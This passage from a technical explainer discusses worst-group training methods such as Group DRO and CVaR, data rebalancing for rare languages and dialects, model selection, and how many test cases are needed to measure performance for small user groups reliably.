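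A developer can also apply a worst-group objective without training or otherwise changing the model. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) uses one to assign weights to existing system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. The weights improve the worst result across groups and quality measures, while average quality stays nearly the same.

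### New examples from the rare group

Extra sampling repeats examples the developer already has. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) raised each of seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training data. This meant sampling each Telugu example about 28 times as often as before, and each Maori example about 1,000 times as often. Results improved on the low-resource languages as a whole and fell slightly on the high-resource ones. But the formula from Dag and colleagues implies that repeating text can add only a limited amount of value, a limit that new text doesn't have.

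More data helps a rare group most if it comes from that group. If a developer doubles the whole dataset in its old proportions, the shortcut remains as useful as before, and the success of cutting majority examples shows that adding more of them can do harm. *Not Safe for All* kept the training set the same size and replaced standard prompts with dialect ones until all six varieties had equal shares. The paper treats this as an upper bound on what better training could achieve, but considers it impractical for dialects with little text.

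The kind of text matters too. In *GigaAM Multilingual*, a large synthetic collection could dominate a language's share of the data after the developers balanced the languages. Weighting the sources within each language helped Kazakh and Kyrgyz most, particularly on spontaneous speech, but had no clear benefit for Uzbek. Similarly, a thousand translated news articles may do little for people who type informal messages.

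### CVaR and Group DRO for users of a recommender system

*Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, January 2025) compared CVaR with Group DRO on groups of actual users. The system it tested is not a language model, but it works somewhat like one. A transformer reads the items a person has viewed and predicts the next. One dataset covers 22,178 users of an online shop, grouped by how many popular items they had viewed. In one version, 15% were niche users, 70% diverse and 15% mainstream. The table shows how highly the system ranked the item each person viewed next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

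| Training | Niche | Diverse | Mainstream | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 0.232 | 0.218 | 0.268 | 0.227 |
| Weighting by group size | 0.238 | 0.217 | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Group DRO | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.264 | 0.229 |
| CVaR | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.268 | 0.237 |

CVaR did best for niche and diverse users without using group labels. But the diverse majority, not the niche users, was the worst-served group to begin with. CVaR also raised the overall score, which suggests it improved the recommender generally instead of moving quality from one group to another. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers chose CVaR's α by the overall validation score and training on the average loss had no comparable setting.

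Group DRO's results depended on which group labels it used. In a test where every user belonged to two groups, one by taste and one by length of history, average training scored 0.212 for niche users. Group DRO raised this to 0.216 when it targeted the taste groups and to 0.224 when it targeted the length groups, so the less obvious labels helped niche users more. CVaR scored highest, at 0.228.

In the most uneven split, only 20 users had long histories, which is too few to measure a gain reliably. Their score was 0.013 with average training and 0.083 with CVaR. Moving one user's item from outside the top 20 to first place raises the group's average by 0.05, so two users could account for the whole difference.

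### Who chooses the final model

Many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose a model. Training produces many candidates, with different settings and stopping points, and researchers usually keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues also tried choosing by average validation accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data, averaged over their four datasets.

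| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Model selection made more difference than the training method. Training on average loss, with group labels used only to select the final model, scored 73.5%, well above the 65.6% for Group DRO with group labels used only in training. A developer who can label only a few examples should therefore reserve them for validation first.

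CVaR also depends on this choice. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 64.4% when they tuned it for the worst group and 36.1% when they tuned it for the average. For Just Train Twice, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%. A small validation set is sometimes enough. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

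*Change is Hard* reports that selecting a model by its accuracy on the worst class, instead of the worst group, works surprisingly well without group labels. This suits a toxicity classifier but not an open-ended chatbot, which has no fixed classes. Speakers of a dialect may also need any kind of answer, so sorting a chatbot's answers into types may not show how well it serves them.

### How many test cases a small group needs

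If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent test cases correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 cases and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%. A test this small cannot reliably detect a gain of five points.

To find how many cases a comparison needs, suppose that a new method raises accuracy from $p_1=0.70$ to $p_2=0.75$ and that each model answers its own set of cases. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

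$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 1{,}250$$

cases, or about 1,300 with a standard correction for counting whole cases. If the group sends 1% of all prompts, a random sample would have to contain about 125,000 prompts to include that many from the group. It's much cheaper to seek out the group's prompts deliberately.

Testing both models on the same cases also helps, because only the cases where they disagree carry information about the difference. If the new model changes 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 470 shared cases are enough.

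Dependence between cases, however, increases the number required. When each speaker contributes $m$ messages and the results for one speaker have a correlation of $r$, the required number is multiplied by $1+(m-1)r$. With ten messages per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,250 cases become 3,500. Adding test cases also doesn't show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. Idrissi and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs for Just Train Twice on CelebA, so a convincing comparison needs several runs of each method.

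Choosing among candidate models adds another error. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% for the group, and the validation set contains 50 cases from the group. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best one would score about 85%. In practice the candidates are tested on the same cases, so the exaggeration is smaller, but the developer still has to measure the chosen model on new cases.

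### Why the lowest score is too low

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy scores. That score is often low partly by chance, so it tends to fall below the true accuracy of the worst-served group. If 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 70% and 50 test cases each, the lowest score will be about 58% on average. With 500 cases each, it will be about 66%.

This bias can reverse a comparison. Suppose Model A has a true accuracy of 80% for 19 groups and 65% for the other, while Model B has 70% for all 20.

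| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy for the worst group | 65% | 70% |
| Expected lowest score, 50 cases per group | 64% | 58% |
| Expected lowest score, 500 cases per group | 65% | 66% |

Model B performs better on its worst group than Model A does, but when each group has only 50 test cases, its measured worst-group result is six points worse. Model B has 20 groups close to its minimum, any of which can score badly by chance, whereas Model A has only one. Small test sets therefore bias the comparison against models that have evened out their performance across groups.

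One remedy is to split the test data, use the first half to identify the worst group, and measure the model's performance on that group with the second half. The second score is unbiased for the selected group. However, the group that scores worst on the first half may not be the one that is really worst, in which case the second score will overstate performance on the true worst group.

### Estimating the worst subpopulation without named groups

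Li and colleagues extend this kind of split to groups that nobody has defined in advance. The developer chooses attributes $Z$, such as age, region or prompt length, and the minimum share α of the population that a subpopulation must make up. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for people with attributes $Z$, the highest mean loss of any such subpopulation is the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$.

We observe only individual losses, not $\mu(Z)$, so the method uses one part of the evaluation data to train a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes. It applies this model to the other part, selects the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss, and averages their predictions. It then corrects this estimate by adding the average of actual minus predicted loss in that tail. When the tail contains exactly a share α of the cases, the corrected estimate equals the mean actual loss of the cases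 predicted to be worst. With this correction, the final error can shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ even if the prediction error shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$.

A developer can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the model meets it. Suppose the expected error rate is 30% for 5% of users, 20% for another 15% of users and 8% for the rest. The overall error rate is then 11%, and the rate for the worst-served 20% of users is 22.5%. If the limit is 20%, the model is guaranteed to meet it only for subpopulations with at least about 24% of users.

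The estimate needs evaluation data that are independent of the training data and representative of the model's future users. It also needs attributes that predict which users are badly served. If nothing in $Z$ is related to dialect, the cases with the highest predicted loss will be an almost random sample with respect to dialect, and the estimate will miss speakers of a badly served dialect. Poor loss predictions also select a subpopulation that isn't the worst, so the corrected estimate tends to make the model look safer than it is.

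Small samples also limit precision when the groups are unnamed. If α = 0.02 and the second part of the data has 2,500 cases, the tail contains 50 cases, and at 70% accuracy the standard error is again about 6.5 points.
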